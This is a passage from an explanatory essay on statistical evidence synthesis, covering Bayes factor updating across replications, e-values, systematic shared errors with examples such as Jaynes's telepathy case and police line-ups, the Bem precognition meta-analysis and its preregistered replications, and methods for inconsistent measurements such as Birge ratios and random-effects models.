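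The difference lies in what the alternative predicts for the second experiment. Under a flat prior, the probability of 17 correct looks out of 22 is 1/23, or 4.3%. Under the null hypothesis it is 0.63%, which gives a ratio of 6.9. But anyone who accepts the alternative and has seen 20 of 30 apes look at the right place in the first experiment no longer thinks every rate is equally likely. Ly and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.81 for the rate after that experiment. With the updated distribution as the prior, the probability of 17 out of 22 rises to 10.3%, and the ratio to 16.4.

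The first experiment therefore gave almost no evidence about whether there was an effect, but a good deal about how large it would be if there was one. The Bayes factor of 1.15 measures only the evidence about whether there was an effect. The two experiments are conditionally independent under the null hypothesis, where the rate is known to be one half, but not under the alternative, where they share an unknown rate, as the runs of Test B shared an unknown unit.

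If the second experiment had come first, its Bayes factor would have been 6.9, and the Bayes factor for the 20 of 30 would then have been 2.7, not 1.15. The combined Bayes factor is 18.96 in either order.

Schwaferts and Augustin (2021), in *Updating Consistency in Bayes Factors*, prove that Bayes factors always update consistently in this way if the posterior distribution from the first data set becomes the prior for the second. They describe how easily researchers can break this rule, as when two teams ask the same question with the same design and prior, each publishes a Bayes factor, and someone writing a review multiplies them. A Bayes factor alone does not contain the information needed for the second calculation, so they conclude that researchers must also report the posterior distributions for the unknown quantity.

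Multiplying separate Bayes factors understates the evidence when the experiments agree, and it can overstate the evidence when they disagree. Suppose 22 of 30 apes look at the right place in one experiment and 8 of 30 in another. Both results are equally far from one half, so each gives the same Bayes factor of 5.9 in favour of an effect. Multiplying them gives 35 to 1 in favour of an effect, but the pooled result, 30 of 60, favours chance by 6 to 1.

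### Bayes factors for a replication

Ly and colleagues use the updating rule to measure what a replication adds to an original study. The psychologists Josine Verhagen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers had proposed comparing two positions. A sceptic holds that there is no effect, and a proponent holds that the effect is whatever the original study suggested, with the uncertainty that the original left. The replication Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that these two positions give to the new data. To calculate it, Verhagen and Wagenmakers had to approximate the posterior distribution from the original study, which is hard for complicated designs. Ly and colleagues avoid this step by rearranging the rule:

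Bayes factor of the replication, given the original = Bayes factor of all the data / Bayes factor of the original

They apply it to a claim that superstition improves golf. In the original experiment, people who heard that their ball had been lucky so far holed 65% of their putts, compared with 48% in a control group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the Bayes factor was only 1.82. A replication with 124 people found a difference of two percentage points. The Bayes factor for all the data was 0.318, and dividing it by 1.82 gives a Bayes factor of 0.175 for the replication, given the original data. The sceptic therefore predicted the replication 5.7 times better than the proponent did.

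The same division works for tables of counts, where the earlier method was impractical. One study concluded that people judge valuable things to be rarer, with a Bayes factor of 2.9. The Bayes factor for the original study and its replication together was 0.298. Dividing 0.298 by 2.9 gives about 0.10, so the replication alone favoured the sceptic's hypothesis by 9.7 to 1.

This method takes the original study at face value. It also requires the replication to resemble the original in ways unrelated to the effect. If everyone in the replication reacts 150 milliseconds more slowly, merging the raw data will increase the apparent variation between people and make the replication look like a failure, even if the effect is the same size as before. Ly and colleagues recommend removing such differences first, for example by subtracting each study's average.

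They also warn of a "replication paradox". Suppose that after the first ape experiment somebody had tested 100 more apes and found that only 25 looked at the right place. The pooled result would be 45 of 130, which the flat alternative predicts 54 times better than chance does. Dividing by the original Bayes factor of 1.15 gives a replication Bayes factor of 47 in favour of the proponent, although the new apes did the opposite of the first group. This happens because the 100 new apes outweigh the original 30, and the alternative includes rates both below and above one half. Restricting the proponent's hypothesis to rates above one half removes the paradox.

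### What the product of separate Bayes factors does answer

The product of separate Bayes factors is the correct answer if each experiment has its own effect, unrelated to the others. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, set out the difference as two integrals. For two experiments with an unknown effect θ and a prior π, the alternative hypothesis gives the data these probabilities:

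Unrelated effects: [∫ P(data 1 | θ) π(θ) dθ] × [∫ P(data 2 | θ) π(θ) dθ]

One shared effect: ∫ P(data 1 | θ) × P(data 2 | θ) × π(θ) dθ

When experiments have unrelated effects, knowing the effect in one does not help predict the other. Each experiment's likelihood is averaged over θ separately, so the Bayes factors multiply. When the experiments share one effect, the product of their likelihoods is averaged over θ once, so the separate Bayes factors cannot simply be multiplied. Datta and colleagues cite Nikolakopoulos and Ntzoufras, who showed in 2021 that naively multiplying Bayes factors across studies can lead to misleading conclusions.

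The two versions of the alternative, one shared rate and two unrelated rates, can also be compared with each other. For the apes, dividing 18.96 by 8 shows that the data favour one shared rate by 2.4 to 1. For the invented results of 22 of 30 and 8 of 30, the data favour two unrelated rates by about 220 to 1. The product of 35 to 1 is then sensible evidence against the hypothesis that chance governed both experiments, but it would be no evidence that apes in general look at the right place. Models between these extremes let the effects differ while still resembling one another, which is often more realistic.

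Researchers do not always say which question they are asking. *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials* (2024) recommends Bayes factors partly because they make it easy to combine evidence from replicated studies. The method multiplies the probabilities of the separate studies' results under each hypothesis, and its formula gives each study its own mean. This suits trials whose true means are unrelated, but for several trials of one drug at one dose in similar patients, it ignores most of the information from earlier trials about the size of the effect.

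### Bayesian Evidence Synthesis

Studies of the same theory sometimes have no common quantity to estimate. One may be an experiment with a numerical outcome and another a survey with yes-or-no answers, and their effect sizes may not be comparable. In 2013 Kuiper and colleagues proposed Bayesian Evidence Synthesis for such cases. Each team translates the theory into a hypothesis about its own data and calculates a Bayes factor for it, and the method deliberately multiplies these Bayes factors. Volker and Klugkist (2023), in *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, explain that the product measures support for the claim that the theory holds in each study, while pooling measures support for the claim that the theory fits the average estimate.

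The hypotheses usually state a direction or an order, such as "the effect is positive". The Bayes factor for such a hypothesis is its fit, the share of the posterior distribution that agrees with it, divided by its complexity, the share of the prior that agrees with it. If the prior is symmetrical around zero, the complexity of "the effect is positive" is one half. If the data leave no doubt that the effect is positive, the fit is 1 and the Bayes factor reaches its maximum of 2. The maximum is this low because the hypothesis is compared with an "unconstrained" one that allows any effect, including a positive one.

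Because of that ceiling, one unlucky study can outweigh two that fit perfectly. Volker and Klugkist give the example of a study with a fit of 0.1 and so a Bayes factor of 0.2. Two further studies with perfect fit contribute a factor of 2 each, and the product is 0.8, still slightly against the hypothesis. The result changes if the hypothesis is compared with its opposite, that the effect is not positive. The study with a fit of 0.1 then has a Bayes factor of 1/9, but a study with a fit of 0.95 has one of 19. Two such studies and the unlucky one together favour a positive effect by 40 to 1.

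Volker and Klugkist tested Bayesian Evidence Synthesis on simulated data, where they knew which hypotheses were true. Three studies of 400 people each gave more support to a true hypothesis than two studies of 800 and one of 25, although the second set had 425 more people in total. They then combined up to 150 studies of 25 people each. Support for a true hypothesis about a positive effect, measured against the unconstrained alternative, fell as the number of studies grew, but it rose when each study had 200 people. A pooled analysis would have treated 150 studies of 25 as one sample of 3,750, but Bayesian Evidence Synthesis treats them as 150 separate tests, most of them too small to detect the effect.

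Comparing a hypothesis with its opposite solved this problem for a single effect, but not for a hypothesis that three effects were all positive. In a small study, at least one of the three estimates is likely to be negative by chance, so each study tended to count against the hypothesis, and adding studies made this worse. Volker and Klugkist suggest splitting such a hypothesis into its parts and testing each one. Comparing a hypothesis with its opposite also worked poorly when the true effect was exactly zero. A positive effect and a non-positive one then fit equally well on average, but in any one series of studies the product moved far above or below 1, and it moved further as studies were added.

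The product of the Bayes factors is still a reasonable summary when several large studies with different designs support a theory, because no average of their estimates could express that support. For small studies that measure the same thing, pooling uses the data better.

### E-values

Some statisticians have looked for a measure of evidence that can be multiplied safely even when nobody knows the size of the effect. One such measure is the e-value, a number, zero or greater, that a researcher calculates from the data by a rule chosen beforehand. The rule must give an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues explain the e-value as the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, like the earlier bets on a coin. A larger payout is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the chance of a payout of £20 or more is again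 at most 1 in 20.

Multiplying e-values is like reinvesting the winnings from a bet. If one bet turns £1 into £4 and a second triples the stake, a bettor who reinvests everything ends with £12. As long as each bet is fair given what has happened before, the whole series is fair too, and the 1 in 20 limit applies to the final amount. The bettor may use the first result to decide whether and how to place the second bet.

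P-values from separate tests cannot simply be multiplied. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1, which encourages a manager to pay for another 30 patients. Fisher's method is then invalid, because it assumes that the researchers would have combined both results whatever the first had been. Suppose a team claims an effect if its first p-value is 0.05 or less, and otherwise runs a second study and claims an effect if Fisher's method gives 0.05 or less. If there is no effect, the team will claim one 7.6% of the time, not 5%. The problem remains even if the manager never pays for the extra patients, as long as a different first result would have persuaded him to.

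A Bayes factor is an e-value whenever the null hypothesis is fully specified, whatever prior the researcher chose for the alternative. The null hypothesis for the apes, a rate of one half, is fully specified, so 1.15 and 6.9 are both e-values, and so is their product, 8. The product is a legitimate measure of evidence against chance, even though it is the wrong Bayes factor for one shared rate. The pooled figure of 18.96 is also an e-value. A bettor who used a flat prior again for the second experiment ended with £8, while a bettor who used the first result to place a better second bet ended with £18.96. Neither could have expected to gain if the apes had been looking at random.

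When the null hypothesis does not fix every parameter, a Bayes factor is not necessarily an e-value. The default Bayes factor for a t-test is one, even though the spread of the measurements is unknown. The four samples with a true effect of 0.2 therefore also form a series of legitimate bets, which turned £1 into 9 pence (a product of 0.092). A single bet on the pooled data would have returned £54. Chugg and colleagues warn that a small e-value is not necessarily evidence for the null hypothesis, since a bettor can also lose by betting badly, as happened here.

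E-values allow this freedom to continue, but they tend to be more conservative than p-values, so they need more extreme data to reach the same threshold. One divided by an e-value is a valid p-value, so the ape data give 0.053 (1/18.96) for the pooled e-value and 0.125 (1/8) for the product of the separate e-values. An ordinary two-sided test on the 37 of 52 gives 0.003. Someone who planned the sample size in advance and kept to it loses a lot of statistical power by using the e-value.

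The loss is greater for someone who has only p-values. Statisticians can convert a p-value into an e-value with a formula called a calibrator, such as 1/(2√p). This formula turns 0.05 into 2.2 and 0.01 into 5, and their product, 11.2, corresponds to a p-value of 0.089. Fisher's method gave 0.0043 for the same two results. Chugg and colleagues say that researchers usually have to design good e-values directly for each problem.

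The other drawback is that a data set has no single e-value. Two analysts who bet differently will report different amounts of evidence, as the two bettors on the apes did. Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on the analyst's choices, though they concede that statisticians agree more about what makes a good p-value than about what makes a good e-value. They also distinguish combining results from matching a pooled analysis. Analysts can always combine e-values from independent studies, but the product of separately designed e-values generally differs from the e-value that someone would have designed for all the data.

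E-values cannot be multiplied if the studies depend on one another in ways that the bettor has not allowed for, but they can still be averaged. The average of several e-values is an e-value, because if each ticket pays at most £1 on average, a set of tickets also pays at most £1 per ticket on average, however the tickets are connected. For the two ape experiments, with a flat prior in each, the average is 4, which is half the product, and it remains valid even if one experiment's errors carried over into the other.

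## What does repetition add when all the runs share an error?

When every run has the same fault, repetition makes the result more precise but no more accurate. If researchers only suspect a fault, a long series of agreeing results can make the fault more probable, and eventually each further agreement can weaken the case for the hypothesis.

### The height of the Emperor of China

E. T. Jaynes illustrated the problem with a fable. Suppose everyone in China knows the Emperor's height to within a metre. Chance error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so if chance were the only source of error, a poll of a billion people would give his height to within 0.03 millimetres. The poll would be less accurate than that because hardly any of them have ever seen him. In the passage quoted in the online post *on the importance of systematic biases in science*, Jaynes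 explains that people have discussed the Emperor and formed a common picture of him, so one person's answer helps to predict another's.

We can write each answer as a sum:

answer = true height + b + e

Here b is the error in the common picture, which is the same for everyone. The personal error e differs from one person to the next, averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The expected square of the error in the average of n answers is

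b² + σ²/n

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance of the average, the only part that repetition reduces.

Suppose the Emperor is 170 centimetres tall, and people's guesses average 190 with a standard deviation of 10. The expected squared error is 400 + 100 = 500 for one person's guess, 401 for the average of a hundred guesses, and almost exactly 400 for the average of a billion. A pollster who asks a billion people will report a standard error of 0.003 millimetres, but the average will still be about 20 centimetres too high.

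Someone who knew that the common picture was 20 centimetres too tall could subtract the error, but someone who knew only that such pictures are typically wrong by about 20 centimetres, in one direction or the other, could not. For the second person, averaging the billion answers would still leave an expected squared error of about 400, the square of the shared error. If people's errors were the same size but independent, the expected squared error would be 500 for one answer and 500/n for the average of n answers, so the billion answers are worth only about 1.25 independent ones.

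Runs can share an error without influencing each other. A commenter on the post points out that polling people in China would not reveal the height of the King of Samoa, even though they have never discussed it. They would all guess from the same general knowledge of how tall men are, so b would be the difference between the king's height and a typical man's.

### An instrument that may be stuck

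The pollster's answers certainly share an error, but in most experiments a shared fault is only a possibility. Suppose an instrument tests a hypothesis H. When it is sound, it reads positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, independently on each run. There is also a 1% chance that it is stuck and reads positive every time. After n positives in a row, the likelihood ratio for H is

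(0.99 × 0.8^n + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1^n + 0.01)

| Positives in a row | Ratio if we ignore the fault | Ratio if we allow for it | Chance that the instrument is stuck, if H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 3 | 512 | 47 | 91% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 41 | 99% |
| 10 | about 1 billion | 12 | nearly 100% |
| 20 | about 10^18 | 2 | nearly 100% |

The ratio rises at first because the early positives make bad luck an unlikely explanation. If H is false, a sound instrument gives three false positives in a row only once in a thousand attempts. After that, a stuck instrument is almost the only way to get the data if H is false. Its 1% contribution to the denominator does not shrink with further positives, so the total levels off at about 0.01.

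The numerator continues to fall, because a sound instrument reads negative one time in five even when H is true. Twenty positives in a row are therefore improbable from a sound instrument whether H is true or false, and a stuck instrument becomes a serious possibility in both cases. A stuck instrument's readings don't depend on H, so the ratio moves towards 1.

The fourth positive result is the first to count against H, because it is more likely if H is false than if H is true. After three positives, the instrument is probably sound if H is true, and the chance of another positive is 80%. If H is false, the instrument is probably stuck, and the chance is 92%.

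A single negative among the positives can make the evidence for H much stronger, because it rules out a stuck instrument. Three positives and a negative favour H by 114 to 1, while four positives favour it by 41 to 1. Nine positives and a negative favour it by about 30 million to 1, compared with 12 to 1 for ten positives.

If a sound instrument never missed a true H, the ratio would climb and level off instead of falling. Its limit would be 100, which is one divided by the probability of the fault. No series of positives can push the ratio above that limit, however good the instrument is when it works.

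### Unanimous witnesses and judges

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in a model of police line-ups. They used experiments with staged crimes, in which 52% of witnesses picked out the culprit when he was present, and estimated from them that a witness would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

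If guilt starts at even odds, its probability peaks at 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

According to the Talmud, a defendant went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, voted to condemn him. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges, and a conviction needed at least 13 votes. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from a study of juries and assumed that in 1% of trials some bias gives each judge a 95% chance of condemning the defendant. With these figures, a vote of 20 to 3 makes guilt 99% probable, but a vote of 23 to 0 makes it only 59% probable. They warn that the real figures would differ, partly because judges talk to one another.

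Their last example comes from cryptography, where programs often have to check whether a very large number is prime. One common test catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so programmers repeat it. After 64 rounds, the chance of accepting a non-prime is at most 2^−128. However, a memory error that changes one bit of the program could make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month. The test's own chance of accepting a non-prime falls below that after 21 rounds, so the other 43 add almost nothing. Error-correcting memory helps far more than extra rounds.

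The fall towards even odds depends on the faulty readings being uninformative. If a faulty test still gives the right answer slightly more often than the wrong one, confidence falls for a while and then climbs slowly back towards certainty. The result also differs if a faulty instrument errs at random instead of sticking, because its readings will usually disagree with one another.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

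In the section "Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers" of his textbook, Jaynes applied similar reasoning to a report of telepathy. In 1954 Soal and Bateman described an experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 guesses, chance would give about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of 77. She got 9,410 hits (25.4%), which is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

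The data favour a telepath with a 25.4% hit rate over pure chance by about 10^136 to 1. If those were the only two possibilities, even someone who began with odds of 10^12 to 1 against telepathy would have to accept it. Jaynes did not, because the same report could have come about in other ways. The experimenters may have made recording mistakes or left out the days when Mrs Stewart did badly. She may have seen the cards in a small mirror, or somebody may have invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

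If deception would produce these figures about as easily as telepathy would, the likelihoods cancel. Chance is no longer a serious candidate, which leaves

P(telepathy | data) ≈ P(telepathy) / [P(telepathy) + P(deception)]

The probabilities on the right are the reader's probabilities before seeing the data. Jaynes gave extrasensory perception a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. Suppose a reader agrees with him and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 probability that an experiment of this kind contains deception that would produce such a hit rate. After about 800 guesses, deception is more probable than chance. By the end, deception is almost certain and extrasensory perception has a probability of 1 in 10 million.

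In this calculation the data make telepathy a thousand times more probable than it was, so Jaynes slightly overstates the point when he writes that such data have the opposite effect from the one intended. But telepathy cannot become any more probable, because another million guesses of the same kind would leave the odds between telepathy and deception at 1 to 10 million, just as further runs of Test B left the odds on H where they were. Jaynes adds that later investigators found other evidence of deception in Soal's work.

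### What would persuade a sceptic?

This argument seems to let a sceptic dismiss any result as a mistake or a fraud. Bem and his co-authors make a version of this complaint in a study discussed below, citing a survey in which 34% of American psychologists said that psi (telepathy, precognition and similar effects) was impossible. If someone gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it.

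Jaynes denies that he is dogmatic in this sense. He rejects Mrs Stewart's telepathy because other explanations fit the same facts and seem more plausible to him, and a proponent could change his mind by ruling them out. Data that are more probable under telepathy than under deception would raise the odds of telepathy relative to deception.

Suppose sceptics design safeguards that would stop 99 in 100 of the tricks and errors they can think of, without hindering a real telepath. A success with these safeguards multiplies the odds for telepathy by 100. Repeating the experiment with the same safeguards adds little evidence, because whatever trick or error got past them once could do so again. Four successes, each with safeguards that close loopholes left by the others, would raise the odds from 1 in 10 million to 10 to 1 in favour.

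Jaynes gives two examples of sceptics who changed their minds. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. In 1803 meteorites fell at Laigle in France and left fragments that scientists could examine, and Laplace was among those convinced. In the second example, Jaynes and Larry Bretthorst reported that their method for analysing signals improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and other researchers did not believe them. Jaynes thought a claim of 50% would have met no resistance. He and Bretthorst won the doubters over by giving away the program, so that anyone could run it on data they chose themselves.

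The complaint does apply to a sceptic who thinks of a new loophole after every success. If the sceptic never says in advance which results would count against trickery, no experiment can change their mind much. In a fair test, both sides agree on the safeguards, and on what each outcome would mean, before anyone sees the data.

### Showing only the heads

A coin-flipper who shows only heads produces a shared error by selection. If she keeps flipping until she has ten heads to show, she will get them whatever the coin's bias, so they are no evidence about it.

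Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that an experimenter reporting coin flips hides all her tails, much as an instrument might be stuck on one reading. If she reports only heads, the likelihood ratio for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time over a fair coin peaks at about 13 to 1 after eight heads and falls to 2 to 1 after twenty. If she reports a tail, the reader knows that she isn't hiding all of them.

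Selective publication can give a whole literature the same error even when researchers report every published measurement correctly. Suppose an effect does not exist, many teams test it on 100 people each, and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction. One study in 40 will be published by chance, and the published studies will report an average effect of about 0.23 standard deviations. Pooling ten of them in the usual way gives an estimate more than seven standard errors from zero. Adding more published studies makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its error of 0.23.

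In this example, ten published studies require about 390 unpublished ones. Far fewer are needed if researchers also select results within each study, which makes the scenario more plausible. A team that measures five unrelated outcomes and reports only the best one will find a significant result in the expected direction 12% of the time when there is no effect. Ten publications then require only about 85 studies in total. Every extra choice, such as which participants to exclude or when to stop collecting data, lowers the number further.

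### Ninety experiments on anticipating the future

Bem's 2011 article on precognition, whose ten statistical comparisons led to the dispute over multiplying Bayes factors, prompted many replications. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments, including Bem's own, from 33 laboratories in 14 countries, with 12,406 participants in total. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with a Z-score of 6.4 and a Bayes factor of about 5 billion in favour of an effect. Without Bem's experiments and others not designed as replications, the average was 0.06 and the Bayes factor was 3,853.

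These figures rule out sampling error as the explanation, so the dispute is about shared error. Bem and colleagues calculated that it would take 544 missing studies, with an average effect close to zero, to reduce the overall effect to a trivial 0.01. They also noted that experiments in peer-reviewed journals had the same average effect as unreviewed ones, which would be unexpected if journals had been rejecting null results.

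Several other methods try to estimate what the average would be without selection. Three gave effects between 0.05 and 0.08. A fourth, the Precision Effect Test, uses the relationship between studies' precision and their results to predict what a study with no sampling error would find. It gave 0.01, with a margin of error that included zero. Bem and colleagues point out that small studies can differ from large ones for reasons other than selection. They conclude that eight of their nine checks support a real effect, but all nine use the same 90 experiments and make different assumptions about how selection works, so the number that agree isn't very informative.

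Wagenmakers, who reviewed an earlier draft of the meta-analysis, argues in the blog post *Bem is Back* that combining biased studies produces a biased answer. He adds that the number of missing studies means little if researchers can get a significant result from any data set by choosing among analyses. He also objects that believers in psi ran almost all the experiments before 2011. He listed 17 published replications that came after Bem's article, many of them by sceptics, and their average effect, weighted by sample size, is −0.002. Bem and colleagues counted 39 replications from that period, including unpublished ones, and found an average effect of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the earlier ones.

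Bem and colleagues calculate that a Bayes factor of several billion would still leave Wagenmakers's team, who had once set the odds against psi at 10^20 to 1, at more than 10^10 to 1 against. But the Bayes factor compares an effect only with no effect. It does not compare psi with selective reporting, so for a reader who takes selective reporting seriously, it shifts the odds too far toward psi.

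Wagenmakers asked proponents of psi to preregister an experiment by publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting any data. If the experiment's Bayes factor reached 20 in favour of psi, he said he would run a joint experiment with them and concede if the data required it.

### The preregistered replications

*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment close to this proposal, the Transparent Psi Project. The researchers chose Bem's curtain experiment because it had the largest average effect in the meta-analysis (0.14, from 14 studies with 863 participants). A panel that included Bem, made up of 15 proponents and 14 opponents of the psi interpretation, approved in advance both the design and a written conclusion for each possible outcome.

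The team tried to prevent every form of selection. The software ran on a central server and sent the results straight to a public repository that kept every earlier version, so nobody could quietly remove a bad session. The researchers fixed the analysis and the possible stopping points in advance. They also counted the guesses of people who quit partway, because excluding those who left after a run of bad luck would bias the result. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session, and outside auditors checked the procedure and the data.

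Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures. They were right 49.89% of the time, compared with 53.07% in Bem's original experiment. The data were 72 times more probable if people were guessing at random than if they had a better than even chance. In simulations, the design had at least a 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%. But if the true rate had been 50.2%, the team would have concluded in favour of chance more than half the time.

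Some parapsychologists believe that certain people consistently guess better than chance and others consistently worse, so that the two groups cancel out and produce a null average. If so, a person's score on the odd-numbered trials should predict their score on the even-numbered ones. Kekecs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.026 between the two scores, which is not distinguishable from zero.

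The result makes it likely that Bem's original finding and the similar ones that followed came from selection or error. It doesn't show which practice was responsible, because the team blocked all the suspected practices at once.

Preregistration cannot remove an error in the apparatus itself. If the software favoured the curtain that people also tend to choose, every laboratory would get the same wrong result, even with fully open records. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, tested for such errors by replacing the participants with a random number generator. The generator cannot foresee anything, so any departure from 50% beyond chance would reveal a fault in the system. In their first study it scored between 49.93% and 50.16% in three sets of trials, all consistent with chance. This check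 would miss an error that arises only when people take part.

In the team's first study, human participants guessed correctly only 49.48% of the time in the standard version of the experiment. Bem had not predicted a rate below 50%, but the shortfall had a p-value of 0.042 in an analysis the team had not planned. To check whether it was real, the researchers preregistered a larger study of 127,000 guesses, which gave 49.65% and a p-value of 0.013. A third study, with 217,800 guesses, gave 50.07%, which is consistent with chance.

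If the team had stopped after the second study, it could have reported an unexpected effect that a preregistered replication had confirmed. Pooling the second and third studies, both planned after the pattern appeared, gives 49.92%, about one standard error below 50%. Walleczek and colleagues have not identified the source of the earlier result and consider a false positive the more plausible explanation. Their controls had found no fault in the apparatus, and the shortfall disappeared in the largest sample, as expected from sampling error but not from a constant shared error.

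## What should be done when repetitions disagree by more than chance?

Sampling error was enough to explain why Walleczek's three studies gave different results. In other series, the results differ too much for chance to be a credible explanation, and researchers need another way to interpret them together.

Suppose four laboratories measure what they believe to be the same quantity and report 1, 5, 2 and 8, each with a standard error of 1. Pooling them by the common-effect method gives an average of 4 with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% interval, from 3.02 to 4.98, contains none of the four results. As Trassinelli and Maxton (2024) point out in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, the pooled error depends only on the stated errors, not on the scatter of the results. It would also be 0.5 if all four laboratories had reported exactly 4.

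The usual check on the scatter is a statistic called Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distance of each result from the pooled average, measured in standard errors:

Q = Σ (result − average)² / SE²

For the four laboratories, Q is 9 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 30. If they are all measuring the same value and have stated their errors correctly, Q should be about 3, the number of results minus one (its degrees of freedom). It would reach 30 about once in 700,000 attempts.

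### Rejecting every hypothesis on offer

Multiplying likelihoods does not reveal this problem, because a large ratio can favour one of two badly fitting hypotheses, as it did with Lakens's 100 coin tosses. In *Statistics as a social activity*, Gelman and O'Rourke (2024) quote Ronald Fisher's remark that combining independent data requires only adding the log-likelihoods, which is the same as multiplying the likelihoods. They reply that this is correct only if nobody questions the model behind the likelihoods, and that questioning it properly requires the raw data from every study.

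Arbital's *Strictly confused* describes a way to reject a hypothesis without having a better one. A hypothesis is "strictly confused" if the actual results are far less probable under it than typical results would be. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a typical sequence of 100 flips has a probability of roughly 10^−14, while a sequence with 50 heads has a probability of about 5 × 10^−53. Someone who saw 50 heads could therefore tell that something was wrong with the 90% hypothesis without ever having thought of a fair coin. The hypothesis that a coin is fair can't be strictly confused, because it makes all sequences of 100 flips equally probable. Even 100 heads would count against it only by comparison with a rival hypothesis, such as a two-headed coin.

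If the four laboratories are measuring a true value of 4, the squared distances of their results from 4 should add up to about 4. They add up to 30, which makes the results about 440,000 times less probable than typical ones. Any other single value makes them even less probable, so every hypothesis that the laboratories are measuring one value with these errors fails. When errors are normal and of known size, the likelihood depends on the results only through this sum of squares, so the test for strict confusion is essentially the Q test.

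A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the test isn't purely Bayesian because it compares the actual results with others that might have occurred, which is what Bayesians dislike about p-values. The commenter thinks the test is legitimate anyway, but that its users should admit it isn't purely Bayesian.

The test can detect conflicts that don't show up in the p-values. Supporters of Yudkowsky's proposal to publish likelihood functions imagine three studies of a coin, with 95% intervals for its chance of heads of 70% to 90%, 53% to 62% and 50.3% to 51.1%. Each study rejects a fair coin, so a reader who counts significant results would find that all three agree, but no two of the intervals overlap. The pooled estimate is 50.8%, which is close to the most precise study's estimate but 5.7 standard errors from the least precise study's estimate, using that study's own standard error.

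A model's failure doesn't show which part of it is wrong. According to Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, the laboratories may be measuring different quantities or may have missed some sources of error. Measurement specialists call the uncertainty from missed sources "dark uncertainty" because it shows up only when somebody compares independent results.

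### Stretching the error bars

Physicists often assume that the laboratories have understated their errors. Nearly a century ago Raymond Birge proposed multiplying all the stated errors by one factor, just large enough to bring the scatter into line with chance. For k results the factor, known as the Birge ratio, is

√(Q / (k − 1))

For the four laboratories it is √(30/3), or 3.16. The average stays at 4, and its standard error grows from 0.5 to 1.58.

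The Particle Data Group, which compiles the properties of subatomic particles, routinely uses this method, as does the CODATA task group that recommends values for the constants of nature. The task group's most awkward case is G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity. Merkatas and colleagues analysed 16 measurements of G and found a Q of 198 (chance alone would typically give about 15), which gives a Birge ratio of 3.6. One measurement from 2010 and another from 2014 differ by about ten times their combined standard error.

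CODATA multiplies these errors by 3.9, because it requires every result to lie within two enlarged standard errors of the recommended value. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), its latest report, kept the factor and the value of G from the previous edition because the measurements had not changed. Merkatas and colleagues think the requirement is too strict, since among 16 results that differ only by chance, there is a 53% probability that at least one lies more than two standard errors out. For the four laboratories, CODATA's rule is more lenient than Birge's. The furthest result is four standard errors from the average, so a factor of 2 would be enough.

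Further measurements reduce the disagreement only slowly. Merkatas and colleagues quote two physicists who estimated that 13 more experiments on G, perhaps 30 years of work, would reduce the Birge ratio by a factor of only 1.4, even if all the new values fell close to the current average.

Stretching the standard error also leaves the average unchanged, which is a weakness when one result is wrong. Trassinelli and Maxton simulated about 20 measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, then added one false result of 1.5 with a stated error a third the size of the others'. That small error gave the false result nearly a third of the weight, which moved the average to 1.166. The Birge ratio widened the standard error from 0.019 to 0.054, but the true value was still three standard errors from the average.

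Their own method treats each stated error as a minimum and allows the real error to be any amount larger. A result far from the others then has little influence, because its error was probably much larger than stated. In the simulation this gave 1.018 ± 0.047. For the four laboratories it gives about 2.6, because it gives less weight to laboratory D's 8 than to the three lower results. The method also widens the margin when nothing is wrong. For simulated data without the false result, its standard error was about twice the ordinary one.

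### Giving each laboratory its own true value

In medicine, researchers usually add to the errors instead of multiplying them. They use a hierarchical model, also called a random-effects model, which has two levels:

true value of laboratory i ~ Normal(μ, tau²)

result of laboratory i ~ Normal(true value of laboratory i, SE²)

The sign ~ means "comes from the distribution". Each laboratory has its own true value, and these values scatter around an overall mean, μ, with standard deviation τ. Each laboratory's result scatters around its own true value because of sampling error. This model follows from judging that the laboratories are exchangeable with one another but the individual measurements are not.

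Under the model, results vary around μ with a variance of tau² + SE². The variance of 1, 5, 2 and 8 is 10. Sampling error accounts for 1 of that, which leaves 9 for tau², so tau is 3. When the stated errors differ, a common formula, due to DerSimonian and Laird, is

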